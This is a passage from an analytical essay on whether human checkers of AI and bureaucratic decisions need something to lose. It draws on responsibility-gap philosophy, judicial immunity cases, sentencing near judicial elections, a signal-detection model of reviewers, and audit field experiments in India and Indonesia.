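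Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call these two conditions a "red herring". People often lack knowledge and control of their own actions too, yet we still hold one another responsible. Hunger, tiredness and hidden biases may affect people's choices, although researchers dispute some of the experiments. People also often make up reasons for what they did without realising it.

Vallor and Vierkant think we are right to blame people because blame helps them become more responsible. They compare responsibility to mountain biking, a skill that takes continual practice. Some of the feedback people need comes from others' anger and the shame it causes. That feedback works only on someone the anger can hurt. A doctor's mistake can harm her patient, and the patient's reaction can harm the doctor, so each is vulnerable to the other. A machine feels no shame, and the people behind it are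 often too numerous and too distant to hear from anyone it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this lack of mutual vulnerability the vulnerability gap.

Vallor and Vierkant illustrate this with a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one version, a clinician makes the mistake and can't explain it even in hindsight, but she and the patient both know she must answer for it. In another, an automated system makes the mistake. A medical professional on a team occasionally checks samples of the system's results, but she has never met the patient, and nobody can tell which team member should face the patient. A third version differs from the second only in that the professional also invented the system, built it and is the only person deploying it. She may be just as unable to explain the error, but she is clearly the person who must answer for it.

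The comparison is a better argument against the importance of knowledge than against the importance of control, because the inventor designed the system and chose to release it, which gave her far more control than a member of a large team. Another of their examples suggests that control still matters. An airline desk agent faces stranded passengers but can neither rebook them nor phone anyone who can. Their anger may hurt her, but it cannot make her more responsible, because she has no power to act differently. So vulnerability is useful only in someone who also has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

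A professional who checks a sample of patients' results is a very common kind of overseer. She may catch many errors, even though no patient knows her name. On Vallor and Vierkant's account, something is still wrong, because patients have nobody they can complain to who owes them an answer.

Vallor and Vierkant also claim that seeing how a mistake affects someone can make later judgments more reliable. A clinician who sees a patient's pain may judge similar cases more carefully, or more often ask a colleague to check her guesses. This differs from deterrence because she learns from the reaction to a mistake she has already made. The benefits officer never gets such a lesson, though an agency could arrange for officers to meet claimants who overturned their refusals on appeal. Vallor and Vierkant do not measure how much such meetings would help.

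Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to older problems of how to assign responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, or when a group acts as one agent. Vallor and Vierkant agree that corporations and bureaucracies had a vulnerability gap long before AI, but they think AI widens it by splitting up actions that used to belong to one person. They do not yet have a remedy. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral student they supervise will work on the problem until about August 2028.

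### The wish to punish someone

An answer may not satisfy the victims. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued in 2016 that many of them will want to see someone punished, and that there may be nobody who deserves it. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm.
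3. So people will want to blame robots, or those responsible for them.
4. But often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve that blame.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody is fit for it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

The fourth step depends on what makes someone deserve punishment. Danaher doubts that robots have the kind of mind that can deserve it. Their makers may neither intend nor foresee what the robots learn to do, and large teams divide the work so finely that no member deserves blame in proportion to the harm.

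Money does not close this gap. An insurance fund can compensate victims, but people may still want someone punished. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not content with fines on banks. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for robots as military commanders answer for troops, but he warns that this can be unjust. He cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although he allegedly did not know about them.

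Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whether people look for someone to blame. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system for the others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from one to seven.

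Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still surprisingly high, above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average rating for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. So people still assigned all of the blame, but shifted some of it from the pilot to the general.

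Kneer and Christen read this as support for Danaher's view of human psychology, but the support is indirect because they asked about responsibility, not punishment. Even if people strongly wish to punish someone, that does not show the wish is justified. Danaher himself fears that it will lead to scapegoating, or to a loss of trust in courts that refuse to scapegoat anyone. He does not claim that anyone must fill the retribution gap, and he notes that it could help people who want the law to rely less on retribution.

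*When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) sets out conditions for filling a responsibility gap. The circumstances must threaten more than trivial harm, and the gap must be unavoidable or there must be reasons to allow it. There must be a way to address the harm that achieves one of the goods responsibility normally provides. There must also be reasons to call on a particular person, and no other way to achieve that good. If a claimant needs her missing rent money, the agency can pay it without finding a culprit. If she needs someone to acknowledge what happened to her, a payment may not be enough, and there may be reason to call on a particular official. Neither need gives the agency a reason to punish a benefits officer who could not have prevented the mistake.

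### Three judges and a rule

Role-reversibility is hard to apply because someone has to say which rule must also be able to apply to the judge. If it is the exact rule in the case, a male judge could not decide whether a woman may end a pregnancy, because he will never be in her position, and neither could a female judge of 70. A citizen could not rule on a deportation either, since states do not normally deport their own citizens.

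On a looser reading, the judge only has to be subject to the law as a whole. The male judge meets this condition, because he can go to prison for theft. But so would every judge in a country that barred women from the bench and passed harsh laws on pregnancy. That country is a clear example of one group ruling another, which is what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want to exclude.

The test works better when applied to the institution. A male judge may rule on pregnancy if women can join the bench on equal terms, because the people bound by the rule could then have been the judges. This fits the jury, where the test is who could have served. It helps less with a foreigner facing deportation, because he usually could not have been the judge, and an argument about citizens ruling themselves barely applies to him.

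A different difficulty is that legitimacy can come from consent as well as from self-rule. Suppose a Brazilian firm and a Korean firm ask a Swiss lawyer to settle a contract dispute. She is a citizen of neither country, and the ruling will never bind her, but few people would call her decision illegitimate, because both firms chose her. So an undemocratic judgment is not always wrong. Consent is weaker when an employer writes arbitration into a contract that workers cannot negotiate. Benefit claimants hardly consent at all, because they cannot take their claim to another state.

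Suppose a constitution makes the president subject to the same tax laws as everyone else, but he appoints the prosecutors and dismisses any who investigate him. He could swap places with any taxpayer only on paper. This is an example of what Pasquale calls "rule by law", under which the authorities stand above the citizens they judge, in contrast to the rule of law.

The president fails the test because he can decide whether the rule applies to him, not because he is unlikely to face a tax trial. A rich benefits officer is also unlikely to claim support, but if she lost her fortune, the rule would apply to her and she could do nothing about it. Reversibility therefore requires that judges have no power to exempt themselves, but not that they have much chance of being judged.

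### Liability to a rule and liability for an error

A person can be subject to a rule without losing anything by applying it badly. Suppose an officer who decides benefit claims may one day claim the same benefit herself, and would lose £10,000 if she were wrongly refused. Skipping a file today doesn't make that refusal more likely, because a different officer will read her claim. Being subject to the rule therefore gives her nothing more to lose by skipping the file.

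Reversibility gives the officer a small reason to want a good system. If she has a 1 in 20 chance of claiming, a reform that cut wrongful refusals from one in 50 claims to one in 500 would be worth £9 to her on average (1/20 × 0.018 × £10,000). It would be worth £180 to someone certain to claim. Reversibility may therefore encourage people to set fair rules, especially if they expect to need them, but it doesn't give an officer a reason to read the next file instead of going home.

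So the moral argument supports the legitimacy version of the condition for decisions that a state imposes on people who have not agreed to them. It neither strengthens nor weakens the reliability version. The exposure it requires is also weaker than a stake, since judges need only be among the people bound by the rules and unable to exempt themselves. The retired volunteer who reviews old refusals meets this requirement, although nothing happens to her if she misses an error.

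If an agency pays a contractor in another country only for decisions that survive an audit, he has a strong stake in accuracy, but the benefit rules will never apply to him. Even if he made no mistakes, claimants could object to being judged by him. The agency could meet that objection by hiring officers from the claimants' own town. But if those officers stopped reading the files, the claimants would have a different complaint, and it would not help them that the officers were neighbours.

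## The argument from impartiality: trusted checkers who are shielded from consequences

A claimant who challenges a wrongful refusal may end up before a judge. By design, a US federal judge earns the same salary whether she gets the case right or wrong, keeps her post for life unless Congress removes her, and cannot be sued over a bad ruling. Yet someone looking for an example of a good check would probably think of a judge long before a benefits officer.

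This suggests an argument against the stake condition:

1. Judges, jurors and auditors are model checks.
2. The law bars them from having an interest in what they decide, and shields many of them from consequences if they decide badly.
3. So a checker does not need a stake.
4. Since lawmakers remove stakes to make checkers trustworthy, having a stake often disqualifies a checker.

People may trust courts for their robes and their history as much as for their accuracy, so trust alone does not establish the first premise. But courts do stop some errors, which is enough to pass the removal test. The second premise is more doubtful because it combines rules that do very different things, such as a ban on auditing a company whose shares you own and a ban on suing judges.

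### Nobody should judge their own cause

Orth (2023) traces the maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause to the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, which concerned a college of physicians that could punish people for practising medicine without a licence and kept half of the fines. The court held that the college could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" at the same time (Vermeule, 2012).

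Thomas Hobbes defended the rule in *Leviathan* by arguing that an arbitrator who would profit from one side's victory has taken, "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe", and that nobody can be obliged to trust him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to a village mayor who tried alcohol cases and collected his costs only when he convicted. The Court ruled that this violated the defendant's rights.

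Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an accountant is not independent if she owns shares in the company she audits or if her fee depends on what she finds.

These rules all target a stake in the verdict. An auditor with shares in her client loses money by reporting bad news, whether or not the news is true. Even without the shares, she has plenty to lose if she audits badly, because investors can sue her and the SEC can bar her from practising before it, so auditors are a poor example for the argument. The SEC's rule does not fully remove their stake in the verdict either, since the company still pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

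### Why judges don't pay for their mistakes

The protections for judges go further. In *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that judges should keep their posts during good behaviour, because judges who needed reappointment would try to please whoever could reappoint them. He added that good lawyers would not give up a lucrative practice for a temporary seat. In No. 79 he defended the rule that Congress may not cut a sitting judge's salary, arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

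Hamilton worried that people would use a judge's pay to influence her verdicts. But if a legislature cannot cut her pay for an unwelcome ruling, it cannot cut it for a careless one either, so protecting her pay also removes part of her stake in accuracy.

Immunity from lawsuits further reduces what a judge has to lose. In 1961, police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested a group of Black and white clergymen who had tried to use a segregated waiting room at a bus terminal. A local judge, Spencer, convicted them and gave each the maximum sentence of four months in jail and a $200 fine. One appealed and won, and the cases against the others were dropped. The clergymen then sued the judge and the police officers for damages.

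In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue Spencer, the judge. A judge has to decide the cases that come before her, including those that arouse the strongest feelings, and the Court thought that the threat of lawsuits from the losers would lead to intimidation rather than "principled and fearless decision-making". A higher court could correct her errors on appeal. The immunity applies even to a judge accused of acting maliciously or corruptly. The police officers in the case were protected only if they had acted in good faith and with probable cause. According to Nahmod Law (2025), a blog about civil rights suits, legislators and prosecutors also have absolute immunity.

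Immunity from lawsuits may remove a judge's stake in accuracy, but it also keeps her from acquiring a stake in who wins. Without it, even a law meant to punish only errors would give her a reason to favor one side, because people sue when they lose, and some losers are much more likely to sue than others. Suppose a landlord sues the judge after half of the cases he loses, while tenants sue after only one loss in 100. If each lawsuit costs the judge $20,000 in time and legal fees, even when she wins the suit, ruling against the landlord costs her $10,000 on average and ruling against a tenant costs her $200.

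Justice William Douglas dissented in *Pierson* because he thought the Court had gone too far. The civil rights statute of 1871 applied to "every person" who violated someone's rights under color of state law, and Congress had passed it knowing that some judges were helping to oppress Black citizens. Douglas would have let people sue judges who knowingly violated their rights, but not judges who made honest mistakes. His rule would have left judges with a stake in being honest, but it would still have protected a judge who failed to read the file.

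### A petition approved in a day

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) shows what can happen when immunity leaves a judge with no reason to examine a petition closely. In July 1971, an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. The petition described Linda as "somewhat retarded", although she attended public school and had moved up each year with her class. Stump approved it the same day without holding a hearing, notifying Linda or appointing anyone to represent her.

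Linda went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. About two years later, when she was married and could not become pregnant, she learned that they had sterilized her instead. She sued the judge, among others.

The justices were uneasy about the case. ABA Journal's *March 28, 1978* reports that Justice Potter Stewart wondered at the hearing whether a judge would also be immune if he let a mother have her child's right hand cut off to cure a habit of stealing. The Court still ruled for Stump, five to three. A judge loses immunity only by acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", and no Indiana law barred his court from considering such a petition.

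In *Pierson*, the Court had relied on appeals to correct judges' errors. In practice, no appeal could correct Stump's approval, because the only party who knew about it was the mother, and she had got what she wanted. Appeals are a limited substitute for penalties because they catch errors only when someone who was harmed finds out in time and has the means to object.

Stump's behaviour fits the incentive argument, but other judges with the same immunity hold hearings every day, and one case is not enough to tell how often immunity makes judges careless.

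### Jurors, who keep almost no stake

A defender of the stake condition can reply that these rules mostly remove the checker's stake in the verdict but leave a stake in accuracy. That is largely true of auditors and partly true of judges, who publish reasons for many of their rulings and may be embarrassed when a higher court reverses them. But an appeal can correct an error even if the judge does not mind being reversed, so appeals do not by themselves show that judges need something to lose.

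The reply is weakest for jurors. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street. The court kept the jurors without food for two nights and fined them when they still would not convict. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison rather than pay. In Bushell's Case, Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him and established that courts may not punish jurors for their verdicts.

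Vaughan reasoned that a judge could not know that a verdict was wrong, because jurors came from the neighbourhood and might know things about the case that the judge did not, and because honest people could draw different conclusions from the same testimony. Courts today exclude jurors who already know about the case, so the first reason mostly no longer applies. The second still holds, and it applies to any overseer whose work involves judgment.

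Bushell and his fellow jurors had a strong stake in convicting, and they acquitted anyway. Jurors today usually give no reasons for a verdict, and in England and the United States the prosecution generally cannot appeal against an acquittal, so no higher court will tell jurors that they acquitted a guilty person. A court can punish a juror who takes a bribe or researches the defendant online, but not one who follows the rules and misjudges a witness.

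The only thing left for the juror to lose is the good opinion of eleven strangers he or she may never see again. If a loss this small counts as a stake, almost every overseer has one, including the benefits officer who wants her colleagues to think well of her.

The example of jurors also casts doubt on the reliability version of the condition, because an individual juror doesn't have to keep up her work for long. She serves for a few days or weeks, usually on a trial that is entirely new to her, and somebody else takes her place before the work becomes routine. If juries check well, a position with almost no stake can remain a real check for centuries as long as the people in it keep changing.

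A welfare agency could copy this by moving staff in and out of review work every few weeks. It would lose some of the skill that comes with practice, and reviewing 200 short files a day would become tedious much sooner than a trial. A juror also spends days on one decision that may send a person to prison, which makes the decision easier to take seriously.

### What judges want

In the early 1970s, economists began analysing judges as people who pursue their own goals, according to the history *Justice Without Romance* (2020). Federal judges were a puzzle for this approach because their jobs and salaries do not depend on how well they work. Richard Posner, himself a federal appeals judge, answered in the subtitle of *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* (Posner, 1993) that they maximise "The Same Thing Everybody Else Does".

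Posner thought that judges, like other people, value leisure, prestige and popularity, and that they also enjoy the work itself. He compared them with citizens who vote because they like having a say, even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. He also compared judging to a game such as chess. A player who wins by moving a rook diagonally has missed the point of playing, and a judge who ignores the law similarly gives up much of what makes judging enjoyable.

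This explains how a judge can have a reason to follow the rules when nobody will punish her for breaking them. It does less to explain why she would make an effort. A judge who enjoys deciding cases may not enjoy reading 600 pages of exhibits first, and since Posner's judges also like leisure, some of them will leave the exhibits to their clerks. The benefits officer's work offers even less enjoyment, because few people would check routine payslips for pleasure and nobody publishes her best decisions for other officers to admire.

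*The Behavior of Federal Judges* remarks on a further risk: "just about anything can move these judges when incentives are so weak." One judge may want to find out what the law is, while another may enjoy abusing lawyers. A third may be a former prosecutor who tends to believe the government, which could matter more than her politics. Without penalties or rewards to pull these judges in the same direction, the quality of their work depends heavily on the motives and experience each brought to the job.

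Professional norms, which are shared expectations about how members of a profession should behave, can narrow the differences. For example, a judge is expected to hear both sides before deciding. Lawyers learn such norms in training, long before they become judges. Some judges follow them because colleagues would otherwise disapprove, which gives these judges a small stake in the form of their reputation. For others, the norms are part of their purpose, because they have come to believe that this is how to decide a case and would follow the norms even if no one were watching.

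In a published judgment that hundreds of lawyers will read, it is hard to tell whether the judge was guided by professional norms or by concern for reputation. The difference is easier to see in work with no audience, such as the petition that Stump approved in a day. If a judge held a hearing in such a case, with only the mother asking for a decision and no appeal in prospect, that would be good evidence that norms can replace penalties. An organisation that shields its overseers from consequences therefore has to appoint and train them carefully.

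### What impartiality costs

Judges may work well without a stake, but that does not show that removing people's interests always improves their judgment. Vermeule calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a "half-truth". He does not deny that interest biases people, but he argues that impartiality competes with other things a good institution needs, including information and motivation.

Medieval English courts chose local jurors, who might know the people involved. Modern courts exclude anyone who knows about the case, which makes jurors less biased but also less informed. A judge who forms a low opinion of the defendant during the trial, however, may usually continue, because she learned what she knows by doing her job and a replacement would have to start again.

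The same problem arises with agencies. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that a state medical board could investigate him, charge him and then decide whether he was guilty. The English court had rejected a similar arrangement in Bonham's Case, but the US Supreme Court allowed the board's, partly because a ban would have ended too many procedures that were working well.

Sometimes nobody impartial is available. The US Constitution forbids cuts to federal judges' pay, so when judges sue over a cut, every federal judge who could hear the case may have a financial interest in the outcome. The courts let one of them hear it anyway, on the principle that a conflict of interest shared by every judge doesn't disqualify any of them.

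Vermeule's argument about motivation bears most directly on the stake condition. He notes that people with a stake in a decision have the greatest incentive to gather information about it. They are also more likely to act, while someone with no stake in the decision may be perfectly fair but do nothing.

This seems to conflict with the case of the officer who earns a bonus for every refusal and gains nothing by reading the file. But a stake in the verdict can make an advocate work harder and still make a judge lazier, because only the judge makes the decision. The officer can refuse the claim herself without any evidence, while a claimant's lawyer has to find evidence that will persuade somebody else to grant it.

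Suppose a batch of files contains 10 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful grants. An impartial reviewer with little reason to work hard finds half of each, 10 errors in total. An advocate for the claimants finds eight of the wrongful refusals and says nothing about the grants. If an advocate for the agency finds eight of the wrongful grants, the two advocates together bring 16 errors to a judge. A judge who recognises 90% of them corrects about 14. She must also reject the bad arguments that both advocates will make about correct decisions, and she can do that fairly only if she has no stake in which side wins.

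James Madison relied on a similar idea in *Federalist* No. 51, where he wanted ambition to "counteract ambition" among the branches of government. Vermeule points out that Madison had warned in No. 10 against letting people judge their own cause, and then proposed to control biased legislators by setting other biased institutions against them. Vermeule doubts that this works, because officials may pursue their own interests or their party's instead of defending their institution. Opposed advocates can also fail as a check when a claimant without a lawyer faces an agency that has several, because the agency then does nearly all of the investigating.

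Vermeule offers no formula for weighing impartiality against effort, and he calls the balancing that designers do "impressionistic". But his argument weakens the claim that an interest disqualifies a checker. An interest may disqualify her from deciding alone, but it may also make her one of the best people to look for errors.

### Sentencing as an election approaches

Many American states do give their judges something to lose. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied trial judges in Pennsylvania, where voters decide every ten years whether to keep each judge. The judges face no opponents and almost all of them win, so they should have as little reason to worry about voters as any elected judge.

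Huber and Gordon analysed 22,095 sentences that 425 judges handed down for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in the 1990s. For each sentence, they recorded the minimum time the defendant had to serve and how far the judge was through her ten-year term. They controlled for the recommended sentence, which reflects the severity of the crime and the defendant's record, and for the defendant's age, sex and race, the number of charges and whether the defendant pleaded guilty.

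Judges became harsher as the vote approached. In the same case, a judge about to face the voters imposed a sentence roughly three to four months longer than a judge at the start of her term would have. The median sentence was about 12 months, so this was an increase of 24 to 37%. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attributed 1,818 to 2,705 additional years of prison to the approaching vote. The higher estimate was 5.9% of all the prison time in their data.

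Elected and appointed judges might sentence differently simply because different people get the job. Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) describe a study of Kansas by Lim, who attributed differences between partisan elections and referendums partly to judges' preferences and partly to the effect of elections on their behaviour. Huber and Gordon largely avoided this problem by comparing each judge's sentences at different points in her term. They still found an effect, though it was smaller, at just under three months.

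A prosecutor's own campaign could not have produced the pattern, because prosecutors in Pennsylvania serve four-year terms and judges in the same district face the voters in different years. The pattern also did not seem to come from judges hearing worse crimes late in their terms, because it also appeared in Philadelphia, which assigns the relevant cases mostly at random once judges have served their first few years.

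Huber and Gordon argue that voters are more likely to hear about a judge's mistake when it is too lenient than when it is too harsh. If a judge releases someone who then commits another crime, the newspapers report it. Nearly every prisoner claims that his sentence is too long, so a sentence that really is too long attracts little attention. In 1986, a Chicago judge lost an election after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. A judge who wants to avoid such a defeat has a reason to be harsh whatever the facts of the case.

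A 1989 experiment that Huber and Gordon cite suggests that people's views of a criminal sentence depend heavily on where they get their information. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer of those who read a more detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. Voters might give judges a stake in accuracy if they followed trials closely, but they give judges a stake in severity when they see only the headlines.

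Huber and Gordon say that judges may be too harsh near an election or too lenient early in their terms, and their study does not show which sentences were right. But similar defendants received different sentences depending on how soon the judge faced an election, which has nothing to do with what the defendants did. Huber and Gordon also warn that review by a governor or a commission might produce the same pattern, and that some people may accept inconsistency in exchange for giving citizens a say.

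Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used data from Pennsylvania, but concluded that judges with a reputation for severity become more lenient before an election, while lenient judges become harsher. Huber and Gordon had looked for this pattern and found that even the judges they classed as harshest added about two and a half months.

The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams identified harsh judges. Huber and Gordon estimated harshness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theory concerns the sentences a judge has already given. Past sentences seem a better guide to a judge's reputation. If Cohen and colleagues are right, elections pull judges towards the middle instead of towards severity, but judges would still be adjusting defendants' sentences to repair their own reputations.

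### Making judges answer for wrong rulings

Some countries have tried to penalize error more directly. Under an Italian law that parliament tightened in 2015, a person harmed by a seriously wrongful ruling can sue the state. If the judge was inexcusably negligent, the state must recover money from her, normally up to half a year's salary. Because the claimant sues the state, the judge avoids most of the cost of defending herself against people angry about losing. Few claims have succeeded, though, so judges hardly expect to pay, and the penalty gives them little extra reason to read the file.

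Poland shows a worse danger, that checkers can be punished for checking. Under changes that began in 2017, a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court could punish judges, even for the content of their rulings. In February 2020, the chamber suspended Judge Paweł Juszczyszyn and cut his pay by 40% for ordering officials to hand over documents that would help him decide whether another judge's appointment was lawful.

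The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in July 2021 that the disciplinary system broke EU law. A few months later it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend the chamber's work, and Poland abolished the chamber in 2022.

On paper, both countries penalised judges for getting the law wrong. In Poland, the people who decided what counted as wrong were appointed through a process that the government had reshaped, and the government cared how judges ruled. A benefits agency that fines its officers for mistakes has a milder version of this problem. If the managers who must cut spending also decide which grants were mistaken, officers will learn to refuse claims. To avoid this, the agency could have someone outside the budget department review a random sample of granted and refused claims without knowing what the officer decided.

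## What happens when checkers gain or lose consequences

Huber and Gordon found that Pennsylvania judges became harsher as a vote approached, but no one can tell from the data whether they also became better at judging. Much of the evidence on checkers' stakes has the same limitation. A penalty may improve a reviewer's sensitivity to errors, or it may only move her threshold for intervening. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

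### Sensitivity and threshold in numbers

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases. A reviewer reads each file and becomes more or less suspicious of the recommendation, but her suspicion is an imperfect guide because some correct recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Suppose her suspicion of correct recommendations follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her suspicion of wrong ones follows the same curve moved up by 1.5. The distance between the curves is her sensitivity, which psychologists write as *d′*. With a *d′* of 1.5, if she saw a correct and a wrong recommendation side by side, she would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time.

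At work she sees one file at a time, so she needs a threshold of suspicion for overriding the machine. Let *F* be what a wrongful override (a false alarm) costs her, and *M* what a missed error costs her. Before she opens a file, the odds against an error are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. She does best to override only when the evidence in the file is strong enough to overcome those odds, after adjusting for the two costs. Her suspicion must be at a level that is more than

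49 × *F* / *M*

times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. This is the benefits officer's earlier rule for granting claims, written in odds instead of probabilities.

With two bell curves 1.5 apart, a suspicion level of *x* is e^(1.5*x* − 1.125) times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation. Setting this equal to 49 × *F* / *M* and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

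*x* = ln(49 × *F* / *M*) / 1.5 + 0.75.

If the two mistakes are equally bad for her, the threshold is about 3.34. Wrong recommendations average 1.5, so she catches only the roughly 3% that look unusually bad even for errors. If a missed error is ten times as bad for her as a wrongful override, 49 becomes 4.9, the threshold falls to 1.81 and she catches about 38%. If a wrongful override is ten times as bad as a missed error, 49 becomes 490, the threshold rises to 4.88 and she catches fewer than 0.1%.

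The table applies these figures to 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. In the last row, the costs are equal again, but the reviewer's sensitivity has risen to 2.5.

| What mistakes cost the reviewer | *d′* | Threshold | Errors caught, out of 200 | Wrongful overrides, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost the same | 1.5 | 3.34 | 7 | 4 |
| A missed error costs ten times as much | 1.5 | 1.81 | 76 | 345 |
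| A wrongful override costs ten times as much | 1.5 | 4.88 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Both cost the same | 2.5 | 2.81 | 76 | 25 |

Two of these reviewers each catch 76 errors. One does it by being more suspicious of everything and also reverses 345 correct recommendations, while the other reads the files better and reverses only 25. They would look equally good if we counted only the errors caught.

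The reviewer who catches seven errors isn't necessarily lazy, even if she looks like a rubber stamp. If she lowered her threshold for overriding, most of her extra overrides would be wrong. An agency that considers missed errors worse than wrongful overrides can penalize her more for missing them, and she will then catch more errors but also make more wrongful overrides. To catch more errors without more wrongful overrides, the agency has to improve her sensitivity. A penalty improves her sensitivity only if she could do better by trying harder.

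The formula gives the best policy for a reviewer who faces these consequences, but real reviewers may not follow it. It also uses the consequences for the reviewer, not the harm to claimants. An agency may believe that missed errors are ten times as bad, but if it reprimands reviewers only for overrides, it should expect results closer to the third row.

### Auditors who no longer worked for the polluter

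The best field evidence on changing what checkers stand to lose comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The plants choose and pay the auditors, although the auditors formally have a stake in accuracy because the regulator can decertify them for filing false reports.

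*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Under this system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit,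 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as being within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off.

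Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied with the limit when working under the new rules. So the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. The extra money alone cannot explain it either, because a firm that was better off would have been better off at every plant it audited.

Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' stake in the verdict, while the repeat visits and pay for accuracy gave them a stronger stake in being accurate. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

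The timing of accuracy pay gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, as one would expect if the plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose sharply, by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution until then, and that removing the conflict of interest and adding repeat visits had not made them fully honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

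Duflo and colleagues compare the repeat visits to the secret tests of the till in Rahman's restaurant. They point out that nobody has to tamper with anything, because pollution already varies unpredictably. An auditor who invents a number therefore cannot know what the engineers will find.

An auditor with a working instrument can usually tell a dirty chimney from a clean one, but under the old system he had no reason to take the measurement and write down the result. The experiment therefore suggests that better incentives can improve checks where the truth is easy to see once somebody looks. Better pay for accuracy would help a benefits officer less, because she may look carefully at an ambiguous file and still not know whether the machine is right.

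### People who have to use the road

People who are affected by an outcome should have a stake in accuracy even when no auditor checks on them. Villagers who will use a new road have a reason to notice if the builders steal the gravel. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads, typically with a grant of about $8,800.

In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to inspect the project. In the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, Olken tried to strengthen the villagers' own monitoring by distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money and, in some villages, adding an anonymous comment form. When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much rock,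 sand and gravel the builders had used. The team also collected local prices and interviewed workers about their wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what officials said they had spent.

Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending on the main parts of the road from 27.7% to 19.2%. The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

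The villagers did reduce one kind of theft. In villages that received invitations without comment forms, missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, while missing materials did not fall. A worker who recovers stolen wages keeps the money, whereas a villager who stops the theft of gravel shares the benefit with everyone who uses the road. Eight per cent of an $8,800 grant is about $700, or 28 cents for each of the 2,500 adults in an average village, which is very little in return for standing up at a meeting to accuse the village head.

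Villagers did not seem to know more about the wages than about the materials. In a household survey, their suspicions of corruption were associated with inflated prices for materials but had almost no connection with missing wages. The invitations also had less effect on missing wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Olken treats this evidence as suggestive, but it fits the idea that villagers pursued their private interests and left the common interest to others.

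Olken did not vary what the government auditors stood to lose, and they had powers the villagers lacked, so the experiment does not show that they were better checkers because they had no stake in the road. The audits mainly changed the incentives of the officials who were building the roads. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and the effect was greatest where the village head faced re-election within two years. It made no significant difference whether the auditors came during construction or only afterwards, so most of the benefit probably came from the threat of an audit.

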